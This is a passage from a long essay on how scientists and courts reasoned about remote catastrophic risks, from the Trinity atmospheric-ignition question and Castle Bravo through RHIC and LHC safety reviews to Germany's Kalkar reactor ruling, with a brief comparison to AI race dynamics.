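Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the earlier work in a 1991 interview, which appears in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). When Teller raised the question in 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of Los Alamos, was alarmed and went to tell Compton, then his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he returned. Teller later had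 Konopinski work on the problem at Los Alamos, where he did what Bethe called much better calculations. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but they never published it.

Almost fifty years after the test, Bethe insisted that the matter had been "absolutely clear" beforehand. Soon after the war, however, he told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. By 1976 he was calling it impossible. He may have been equally sure all along and merely more careful in front of senators, but the difference matters for reconstructing what the physicists could have claimed in 1945.

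Teller's October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi is better evidence, because he wrote it only three months after the test. He told Fermi there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make its risks look small compared with those already taken, but he had no obvious reason to invent the longer extrapolations.

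So by July 1945 several of the world's best physicists had examined the danger and rejected it, based on calculations that were probably rougher than those in LA-602. They had not proved that the atmosphere couldn't ignite, but they had much better grounds for going ahead than in the popular story, in which they set off the bomb without knowing whether the air would burn.

### Three in a million

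Rudner asked in 1953 how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had required. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an apparent answer in an article for *The American Weekly*, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. She described a conversation with Compton about Oppenheimer's visit. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown that the chance of vaporizing the earth was more than "approximately three in one million". The figure came out slightly lower, she wrote, and the project continued.

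If Compton did set such a threshold, we can use the break-even formula from the previous section to see roughly what it implied. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million of killing them all equals about 6,900 expected deaths. A bomb expected to shorten the war by even a few days might have saved more lives than that, so by this count the threshold is quite strict. But the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and Compton may have cared a great deal about them. Buck also quotes him as saying that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That is hard to reconcile with accepting a chance of almost three in a million, much as Buffon's horror of ruin is hard to reconcile with his rule for ignoring small chances.

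The number received little scrutiny until 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When the government asked the Livermore laboratory to reassess the danger, its director, Roger Batzel, also called a reaction in the air or the sea "completely impossible", citing extremely conservative calculations.

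Later accounts also changed the number. In a note to the Bethe interview, Horgan gives Compton's figure as slightly less than "one in three million", and he repeats it in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. That is one ninth of the figure Buck printed, three in a million. The change was probably an honest mistake, since the two phrases sound alike, but a reader who saw only the later version would think Compton had set a much stricter standard.

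Buck's article is evidence that Compton, fourteen years after the test, remembered or was willing to describe a threshold of about three in a million, but it is poor evidence that anyone calculated such a probability. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energies, and no one could derive a chance of three in a million from their report. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's, but Bethe was hostile to the story and could not know everything that Compton and Oppenheimer had said to each other in 1942.

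Bethe's phrase "not a matter of probabilities" can also mislead, because the relevant probability before the test was the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. That chance was above zero even if ignition was impossible. Bethe was right in the sense that whether nitrogen can sustain a chain reaction is a fixed fact about nature, but people can be unsure of a fixed fact, as they can be of the answer to a sum.

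### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, bomb designers did make a serious mistake about a nuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But in the explosion, fast neutrons struck the lithium-7, which also produced tritium.

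According to press figures from that April, repeated in *experiment in annihilation*, the designers expected a yield of four to six megatons and got about fourteen. Historians now usually give six and fifteen, which makes the explosion two and a half times as powerful as predicted. It overwhelmed some of the instruments meant to record it, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

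These designers belonged to the same community of experts that had dismissed atmospheric ignition, and by then they had years more data. Their mistake shows that experts can do the arithmetic correctly and understand the known reactions well, yet still be wrong because a reaction they all set aside turns out to matter. A 2.5-fold error in the energy gained would also have eliminated the smallest safety factor in LA-602, although no bomb could have heated the air to the temperature where that factor applies.

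But the Bravo designers were estimating the yield, which they could get wrong in either direction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they looked for reactions they might have neglected. They considered what would happen if the protons, neutrons and helium nuclei from the first round of fusion struck fresh nitrogen. The measurements they had for neutrons and helium nuclei gave cross sections of at most about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns they had already assumed for nitrogen. They also judged a rarer form of nitrogen too scarce to matter. If the Bravo designers had asked for the largest yield that any component of the fuel could conceivably produce, they might have looked harder at lithium-7.

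Castle Bravo is therefore a strong reason to distrust experts' best estimates and a weaker reason to distrust their bounds. It does not support the claim that the atmosphere was ever in danger, but it suggests that the doubts on the last page of LA-602 were more than a formality.

### Who knew and who decided

Very few people took part in deciding to accept whatever risk remained. The Berkeley group knew of the question, and Oppenheimer told Compton. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior wartime science adviser, clearly knew too. When the flash of the Trinity test lasted longer than he had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility that people around him had joked about minutes earlier. Fermi had offered to take bets on whether the explosion would ignite the air. Bethe recalled that he was completely certain it would not, and worried only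 that a component he had helped design would fail.

It is much less clear whether anyone outside this circle had a say. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), reported finding no evidence that the scientists ever put the question to civilian authorities in the United States. If he is right, the scientists judged both whether the danger was real and how much danger was acceptable. Jeffrey would have had them report on whether the danger was real and leave the decision about how much was acceptable to people with the authority to answer for it.

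Some evidence suggests that Hitler heard about the problem. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not give a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be controlled "with absolute certainty". Speer wrote that Hitler was plainly not delighted by the idea that the earth might turn into a glowing star. Speer's memoirs are not entirely reliable, and Inside Science attributes the end of Germany's attempt to build a bomb mainly to logistics.

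The fear of a German bomb was a serious reason to continue in 1942. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Germany had a secret military nuclear project in 1939, three years before the American programme was properly funded. If Hitler alone had obtained the bomb, the consequences might have been terrible and permanent, so stopping work was also a grave risk. In that situation it can be reasonable to accept a danger that would be intolerable if waiting were safe.

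This reason no longer applied by the time of the test. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before Trinity, and its scientists had not come close to building a bomb. According to Ord, the evidence suggests that they had not even considered the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs. The war with Japan continued, and the project's managers were working to a strict timetable because they wanted a bomb before the war ended. But Japan was not about to build one. If they had spent another month checking the calculations, more people would have died in the war, but no enemy would have got the bomb first. Nothing in the accounts of the test suggests that anyone reopened the question when Germany surrendered.

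Compton saw that the interests of the United States could conflict with those of everyone else. In his book *Atomic Quest* (1956), which CERN Courier quotes, he called General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, a classic example of the patriot, and recalled asking him whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. People in other countries would also have suffered if the atmosphere had ignited, but almost none of them had a say in whether the test went ahead.

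The physicist Percy Bridgman made a more direct objection in March 1946, before a planned underwater test. Bridgman, who would win a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what might happen in new territory. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves, but whether it changed anything is unclear.

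Taken literally, Bridgman's standard would forbid almost every new experiment, because someone can always imagine an unknown mechanism that ends the world. But he was right that the specialists' confidence, however well founded, did not give outsiders an argument they could assess. A written bounding argument is easier for them to evaluate. An outside physicist who received LA-602 could have checked each assumption and searched for a missing reaction, neither of which is possible with Bethe's assurance that he was completely certain.

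### The dispute over the precedent for AI

In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that he feared an AI race with China more than competition between American companies. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project. He wrote that its scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran the test anyway.

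A critic who had worked through LA-602 replied that this was false. The feared reaction involved nitrogen rather than oxygen, and before going ahead the physicists had found its probability to be zero "with reasonable certainty". In the critic's view, the Los Alamos scientists were a model of caution, and Zhao's comparison is unfair to them.

The critic is right about the nitrogen and mostly right about the sequence of events. Zhao's version leaves out the calculations, which are the best part of the story. But even in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't claim that the probability of ignition was zero, and the critic uses their report from that year to show what physicists knew in 1945. Teller's remark about longer extrapolations suggests that physicists knew somewhat less in 1945.

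Zhao's main point is that rivals in a race will accept excessive risks. This point does not depend on whether the air could burn, and the Manhattan Project offers only limited support for it. Fear of Germany helped start the project, which continued after Germany had lost, but the physicists did not skip the safety calculation to save time.

The comparison between the first nuclear test and advanced AI is weakest on whether the risk can be calculated. In 1942 Bethe could name the feared reaction and begin calculating its likelihood the same day. Air contains only a few kinds of nuclei, and physicists could put an upper limit on the energy each might release. Nobody can yet list the ways an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe and put an upper limit on the risk from each. Max Tegmark and colleagues have nevertheless given the name "Compton constant" to an estimated probability of losing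 control of one.

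## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

The Los Alamos physicists weighed the danger to the atmosphere in secret, but the next physicists to face such a question did so in public and without wartime pressure. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light.

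The alarm began partly by accident. After a letter to *Scientific American* suggested that RHIC might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply to calm people's fears. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek thought a black hole was not credible, but he mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets, lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press kept asking about it. John Marburger, the laboratory's director, then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

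### Strange matter, vacuum decay and black holes

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest volume it could occupy, gravity would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²².

Vacuum decay is a stranger idea. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

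The reviewers spent most of their effort on strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain heavier strange quarks. It could threaten the Earth only if it were stable in bulk, if small lumps of it, called strangelets, lasted long enough to come to rest, if collisions could produce them, and if they had negative charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the nearest solid, as an ordinary nucleus does. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), this might reduce the Earth to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

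Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions unlikely. Strangelets are cold and heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. The team extrapolated from the rate at which earlier collisions had formed small nuclei, and estimated a chance of roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever make a negative strangelet about as heavy as a neon nucleus. But nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so physicists also looked for evidence that did not depend on the theory.

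### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei with more energy than any in RHIC. They have struck the Moon, the planets and one another for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should have happened by now.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to show that accelerators were very unlikely to trigger vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between heavy nuclei had occurred in the part of the past that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the risk was at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. If only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold are counted, this limit rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

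The argument from the Moon's survival has a gap for strangelets and black holes. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so whatever they produce can be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one of either kind could stay and grow. The Moon may therefore have survived only because no strangelet or black hole ever came to rest there.

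Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A small fraction of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any strangelets they produced would be slow. The strangelets would drift in interstellar gas until a new star swept them up, and would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that someone would have noticed if strangelets caused more than a third of them. This limits the chance of producing a slow strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years. If strange matter destroyed stars too slowly to cause a visible explosion, the bound would be a hundred times weaker.

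They made this calculation with pessimistic assumptions, including that only very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above can make strangelets. But they also assumed that a strangelet would last for the millions of years it takes a star to form. A strangelet that decayed after a millionth of a second would vanish harmlessly in space, yet at RHIC it would have time to reach solid matter and start growing.

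A short lifetime does not weaken the argument from the Moon, since a strangelet produced there would have as much time to react as one produced at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues therefore returned to that argument and assumed that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive. Their bound on the risk depended heavily on which collisions they counted. If iron nuclei at the energies of older accelerators can make strangelets as easily as RHIC can, the Moon's survival limits the risk to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If RHIC's energy is necessary, the bound weakens to 10⁻⁵. If both gold nuclei and RHIC's energy are necessary, the Moon's survival provides no useful bound.

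They conceded that someone who chose the worst assumption at every step could get around all the observational limits, but pointed out that this does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They were confident mainly because of the physics that made strangelets so hard to produce, and they used the evidence from the Moon as backup.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a subtler flaw in arguing from our survival, which Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves in places that have survived, so even if catastrophes were common, the few remaining observers would look back on an unbroken history. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This matters most for vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming because it would arrive together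 with its own light. It matters less for strangelets that consume distant stars, since we could survive seeing those stars explode.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument with estimates of when planets formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year. The danger still looked remote, but the argument now also depended on a model of planet formation and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers.

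### Kent's multiplication

A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is less reassuring when converted to expected deaths. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by a world population of six billion and got 120. The weakest lunar bound that set any limit allowed 60,000. The same multiplication gives the other figures in this table.

| Source | Evidence and main assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
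|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon; iron at lower energies is enough | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon; gold is necessary, lower energies are enough | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon; iron is enough, RHIC's energy is necessary | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | Supernovae; strangelets last until stars form | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues | Same, with slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
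| Tegmark and Bostrom | Late formation of the Earth | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.06 |

Kent argued that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A risk-averse society should consider a gamble with the same expected number of deaths at least as bad. Alvaro De Rújula, who had helped derive the bound on the risk, told *New Scientist* that multiplying it by the global population was "absurd". But that multiplication is the ordinary calculation of expected value, and anyone who rejects it needs some other way to account for the size of the disaster.

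These figures, including the 120 deaths, are upper bounds rather than forecasts, and as Kent stressed, the true risk may be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

In the first version of their RHIC review, Jaffe and colleagues said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent objected, and lowered the limits tenfold. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the expected number of disasters in that time would be one, so the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

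In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how able physicists could have made such a mistake. Suppose RHIC were sure to produce a dangerous strangelet. On the reviewers' most cautious original assumptions, cosmic rays would then have produced about 10,000 on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, which can seem like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC's chance of producing one were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be *e*⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

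Kent derived an acceptable limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not tolerate a risk above about one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaled to the death of everyone alive, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future lives lowers it to about 10⁻²² if humanity might otherwise last a billion years. Of all the empirical bounds, only the one on vacuum decay is that small.

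Kent's limits may be too strict, because they leave out the benefits. He granted that research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and when the feared risk is 10⁻¹⁵, even a remote chance of this could outweigh it. He had less sympathy for the suggestion that an experiment is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids. He estimated the probability of asteroids wiping out humanity at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Nobody would let a factory kill 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die of old age.

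### Dead stars and the Large Hadron Collider

While this debate went on, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had by then undermined the assumptions on which Wilczek dismissed the possibility of black holes in 1999. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be far stronger at short distances than he had assumed, and the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes.

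Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off Hawking radiation. The theory had passed many consistency checks, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporate. Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if the theory were wrong in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

Giddings and Mangano began with black holes that carry electric charge. Cosmic rays would produce these too, and electrical forces would slow them enough to stop the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes appear to be harmless. A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, so one produced by a cosmic ray could fly straight through either. It is hard to see how a black hole could lose its charge without also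 evaporating, since similar quantum principles govern both processes. Giddings and Mangano assumed that it could anyway, and looked for something dense enough to stop a neutral black hole.

The safety argument compares the Earth with white dwarfs, which are dead stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's, and with neutron stars, which are even denser. It assumes that a captured black hole grows as fast as physics allows in the Earth and as slowly as physics allows in a dead star. The result depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow to a dangerous size inside the Earth before the Sun died. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see, some of which are more than a billion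 years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every possible distance.

Neutron stars have strong magnetic fields that deflect many cosmic rays, but some neutron stars have a companion star. A cosmic ray could strike the companion and produce a neutral black hole, which would pass through the field and into the neutron star. The black hole would consume the neutron star within about ten million years, yet some of these pairs have lasted a billion years.

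Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes from the LHC posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". One supporting argument relied on cosmic neutrinos that nobody had yet detected, and they said they would not take it "with absolute certainty". CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion about black holes and found "no basis for any concerns" about any new particles or forms of matter.

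### The probability that the argument is wrong

A bounding argument such as the one in LA-602 protects against errors in the inputs but not against flaws in the reasoning. Ord and colleagues showed how to account for argument failure, which occurs when a wrong theory, model or calculation makes a safety argument unsound.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

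P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(*X*|*A*) for the probability of *X* if *A* is true, we get

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

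P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even a report that declares a catastrophe impossible leaves some risk, because P(*X*|*A*) = 0 removes only the first term.

Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong makes a negligible difference to most risk estimates. If the reported chance of failure is 10%, adding one in a million barely changes it. Extra doubt can also lower an estimate that was close to certainty. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any doubt about the argument will raise the estimate.

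### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divided a sound argument into an adequate theory (*T*), an adequate model (*M*) and a correct calculation (*C*), so that

P(*A*) = P(*T*) P(*M*|*T*) P(*C*).

To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of the positions and masses of the relevant bodies, and a calculation of their paths. If each part had a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the whole argument would have a 99.7% chance.

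An argument can fail because of a flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that did not include radioactivity because nobody had discovered it yet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

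The statistics on such errors are patchy. Journals in one large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one estimate from a statistical model is that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although they know that a mistake can kill a patient.

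Particle physicists are probably better at arithmetic than tired doctors, and many errors in published papers do not affect the conclusion. But physicists' arguments are much longer than a drug calculation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than 100,000 times the bound the argument sets on the risk. The statistics make a failure rate of one in a billion unbelievable for a collider report, though they do not establish that 1 in 1,000 is the right rate.

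### What follows if the argument fails

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so only the numbers are open to dispute. P(*X*|not *A*) is the hardest to estimate, because an argument can fail in many ways. Anyone who could list them all and estimate the danger of each could probably repair the argument.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. String theory undermined Wilczek's argument that colliders would not produce black holes, but that did not make colliders dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning about RHIC, and after they corrected it, a bound still held in a new form. The fact that a safety argument may be wrong is not enough to conclude that the Earth is in danger without a reason to think the danger was plausible in the absence of that argument.

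How plausible it was depends on how much *A* includes. If *A* covers only the reasoning about white dwarfs and neutron stars, and that reasoning fails, the LHC would still have to produce a black hole that doesn't evaporate and that loses its charge before anyone was in danger. If *A* includes everything physicists believe about black holes, its failure would be far more alarming but also less likely. An analyst who combines the high failure rate of a single argument with the danger we would face if all of them failed will exaggerate the risk.

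A safety case is more reliable when it rests on independent arguments. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way, because their reasoning about dense stars matters only if any black holes the collider produced did not evaporate and did lose their charge.

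But arguments in physics are rarely independent. Kent noted that the empirical bounds on strangelets also rely on theoretical assumptions, so one error about strange matter could undermine both the bounds and the theoretical arguments. Suppose each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on its own, and there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that invalidates all three. The chance that all three fail independently is only 1 in a billion, so the shared mistake accounts for almost all the remaining doubt. A fourth argument with the same weakness would hardly reduce that doubt.

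One could object that the reasoning of Ord and colleagues forbids everything, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but less well for colliders, because physicists have described particular ways in which running a collider could cause harm, and nobody has suggested a comparable danger in leaving it off.

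They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would be about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Their verdict on the LHC

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be to keep expected deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the safety argument contains a serious error and a disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's would contain a serious error, which means the chance of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, which the safety report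 had not provided.

"Probing the Improbable" called the LHC safety work commendably thorough and did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. But it held that this work should not be the final word, and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should examine the chance of error, the acceptable number of deaths and the value of future generations. It correctly predicted that the LHC would start without that review.

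Their demand was reasonable, though it may not have been very hard to meet for black holes. Even if the argument from dense stars has failed, a disaster requires that gravity be strong enough for the LHC to make black holes, that the black holes fail to evaporate, and that they then lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano reported that most physicists thought strong gravity somewhat unlikely and stable black holes exceedingly improbable. Even a one-in-ten chance for each condition, given the ones before it, would make the combined chance 0.1%, which is within the limit.

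But a limit of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths from RHIC, and with that limit the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong would have to be below 0.0015%. The estimate also covers only the kind of black hole physicists had thought of. A reasonable person could have approved the LHC on this evidence, but the report's confident conclusion was not enough by itself to justify approval.

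### Who can judge the experts

A judge or a funding body cannot check 30 steps of astrophysics, so it has to rely on experts, most of whom work in the field. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote their defence of RHIC at CERN, which was planning similar experiments, and Mangano was a CERN physicist too. Brookhaven's director chose the people who reviewed the lab's machine. Even Kent, who called for experts with no stake in the experiments, thanked CERN for financial support.

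None of this makes the physicists' calculations wrong. They would have died with everyone else in a catastrophe, so they had no motive to hide a danger they believed in. But they stood to gain far more from the experiments than most people who would share the risk, and someone who expects a machine to be safe may check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one.

Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, lists the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles to judging such claims. In his view, courts abandon the rule of law when people may need it most if they simply defer to the experimenters, but could end fundamental research if they forbid every uncertain risk. He wants judges to assess the people and institutions behind the risk assessment. They would look for untested theory, faulty scientific work, credulity, neglected problems,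 assessors who are not independent, and signs of fraud.

Judges are used to asking who chose a review panel and whether its members changed their minds, and they can find out without being able to calculate how fast a black hole grows. A judge looking into RHIC would have learned that the reviewers had withdrawn their reassuring description of the risk. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly based on the original description, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

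Johnson thinks the risk of a flawed assessment cannot be quantified, but his questions help a judge form a rough idea of P(not *A*). They help much less with P(*X*|not *A*), because a biased panel may be defending a safe machine. And if every qualified expert has some connection to the field, a strict test of independence would count against every large experiment, whether or not it is safe.

A funder could reduce this problem by seeking agreement on an acceptable level of risk long before an experiment, as Kent proposed, so that nobody could adjust the threshold to fit the result. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team should try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. The second team need not be collider physicists. For example, the defence of the LHC relies heavily on the ages of white dwarfs, which an astronomer who studies them can check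 without caring whether the LHC runs.

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC reached record energies in 2010, and neither has destroyed the Earth. This is good evidence that a fast disaster was not likely, but poor evidence against a risk of one in a million per year, because we would almost certainly have survived that too. It also cannot rule out slow disasters. With two extra dimensions, even the fastest black hole growth that Giddings and Mangano allowed for would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so their case against that danger still depends on evidence from dead stars.

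Experience with one machine can still inform a decision about the next. In 1999 Dar and colleagues found that their argument gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC than at RHIC, and they advised strengthening the argument. By 2008 CERN's reviewers could use data from RHIC, which supported the view that strangelets were too hard to produce. Brookhaven had no such data when it first switched RHIC on.

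## Nuclear reactors and the legal standard of practical exclusion

Unlike the collider physicists, reactor engineers in West Germany worked under a statute that set a safety standard, and in 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court decided how much certainty it required. The court held that a reactor may operate if serious damage is "practically excluded", meaning so improbable that the authorities may treat it as excluded even though it could still happen.

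### The Kalkar case

The dispute concerned the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can then serve as fuel. They also have a weakness that most water-cooled reactors lack. In most water-cooled reactors the chain reaction dies down if the water is lost. If the fuel of a fast breeder melts and slumps together, the reaction may speed up and end in an explosion. (Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question of atmospheric ignition, helped estimate the size of such an explosion in 1956.)

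The licensing authorities issued a first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to stop the project. A local court dismissed the claim, but in 1977 the appeal court in Münster doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the appeal court thought section 7 violated the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy by allowing fast breeders to be licensed. It believed parliament had to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such wide consequences, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

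Kommers (1997), in *Kalkar Case 1*, translates the main parts of the decision of 8 August 1978, which upheld the Act. Section 7 allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges thought this vague phrase protected people better than fixed rules, which would soon be out of date. It was also stricter than the alternatives. A law that refers to generally recognized technical rules requires only what most practising engineers accept, and so lags behind new methods. Under section 7 the authorities had to keep up with the science, and the court added that they could not grant a licence if scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers could not yet build it.

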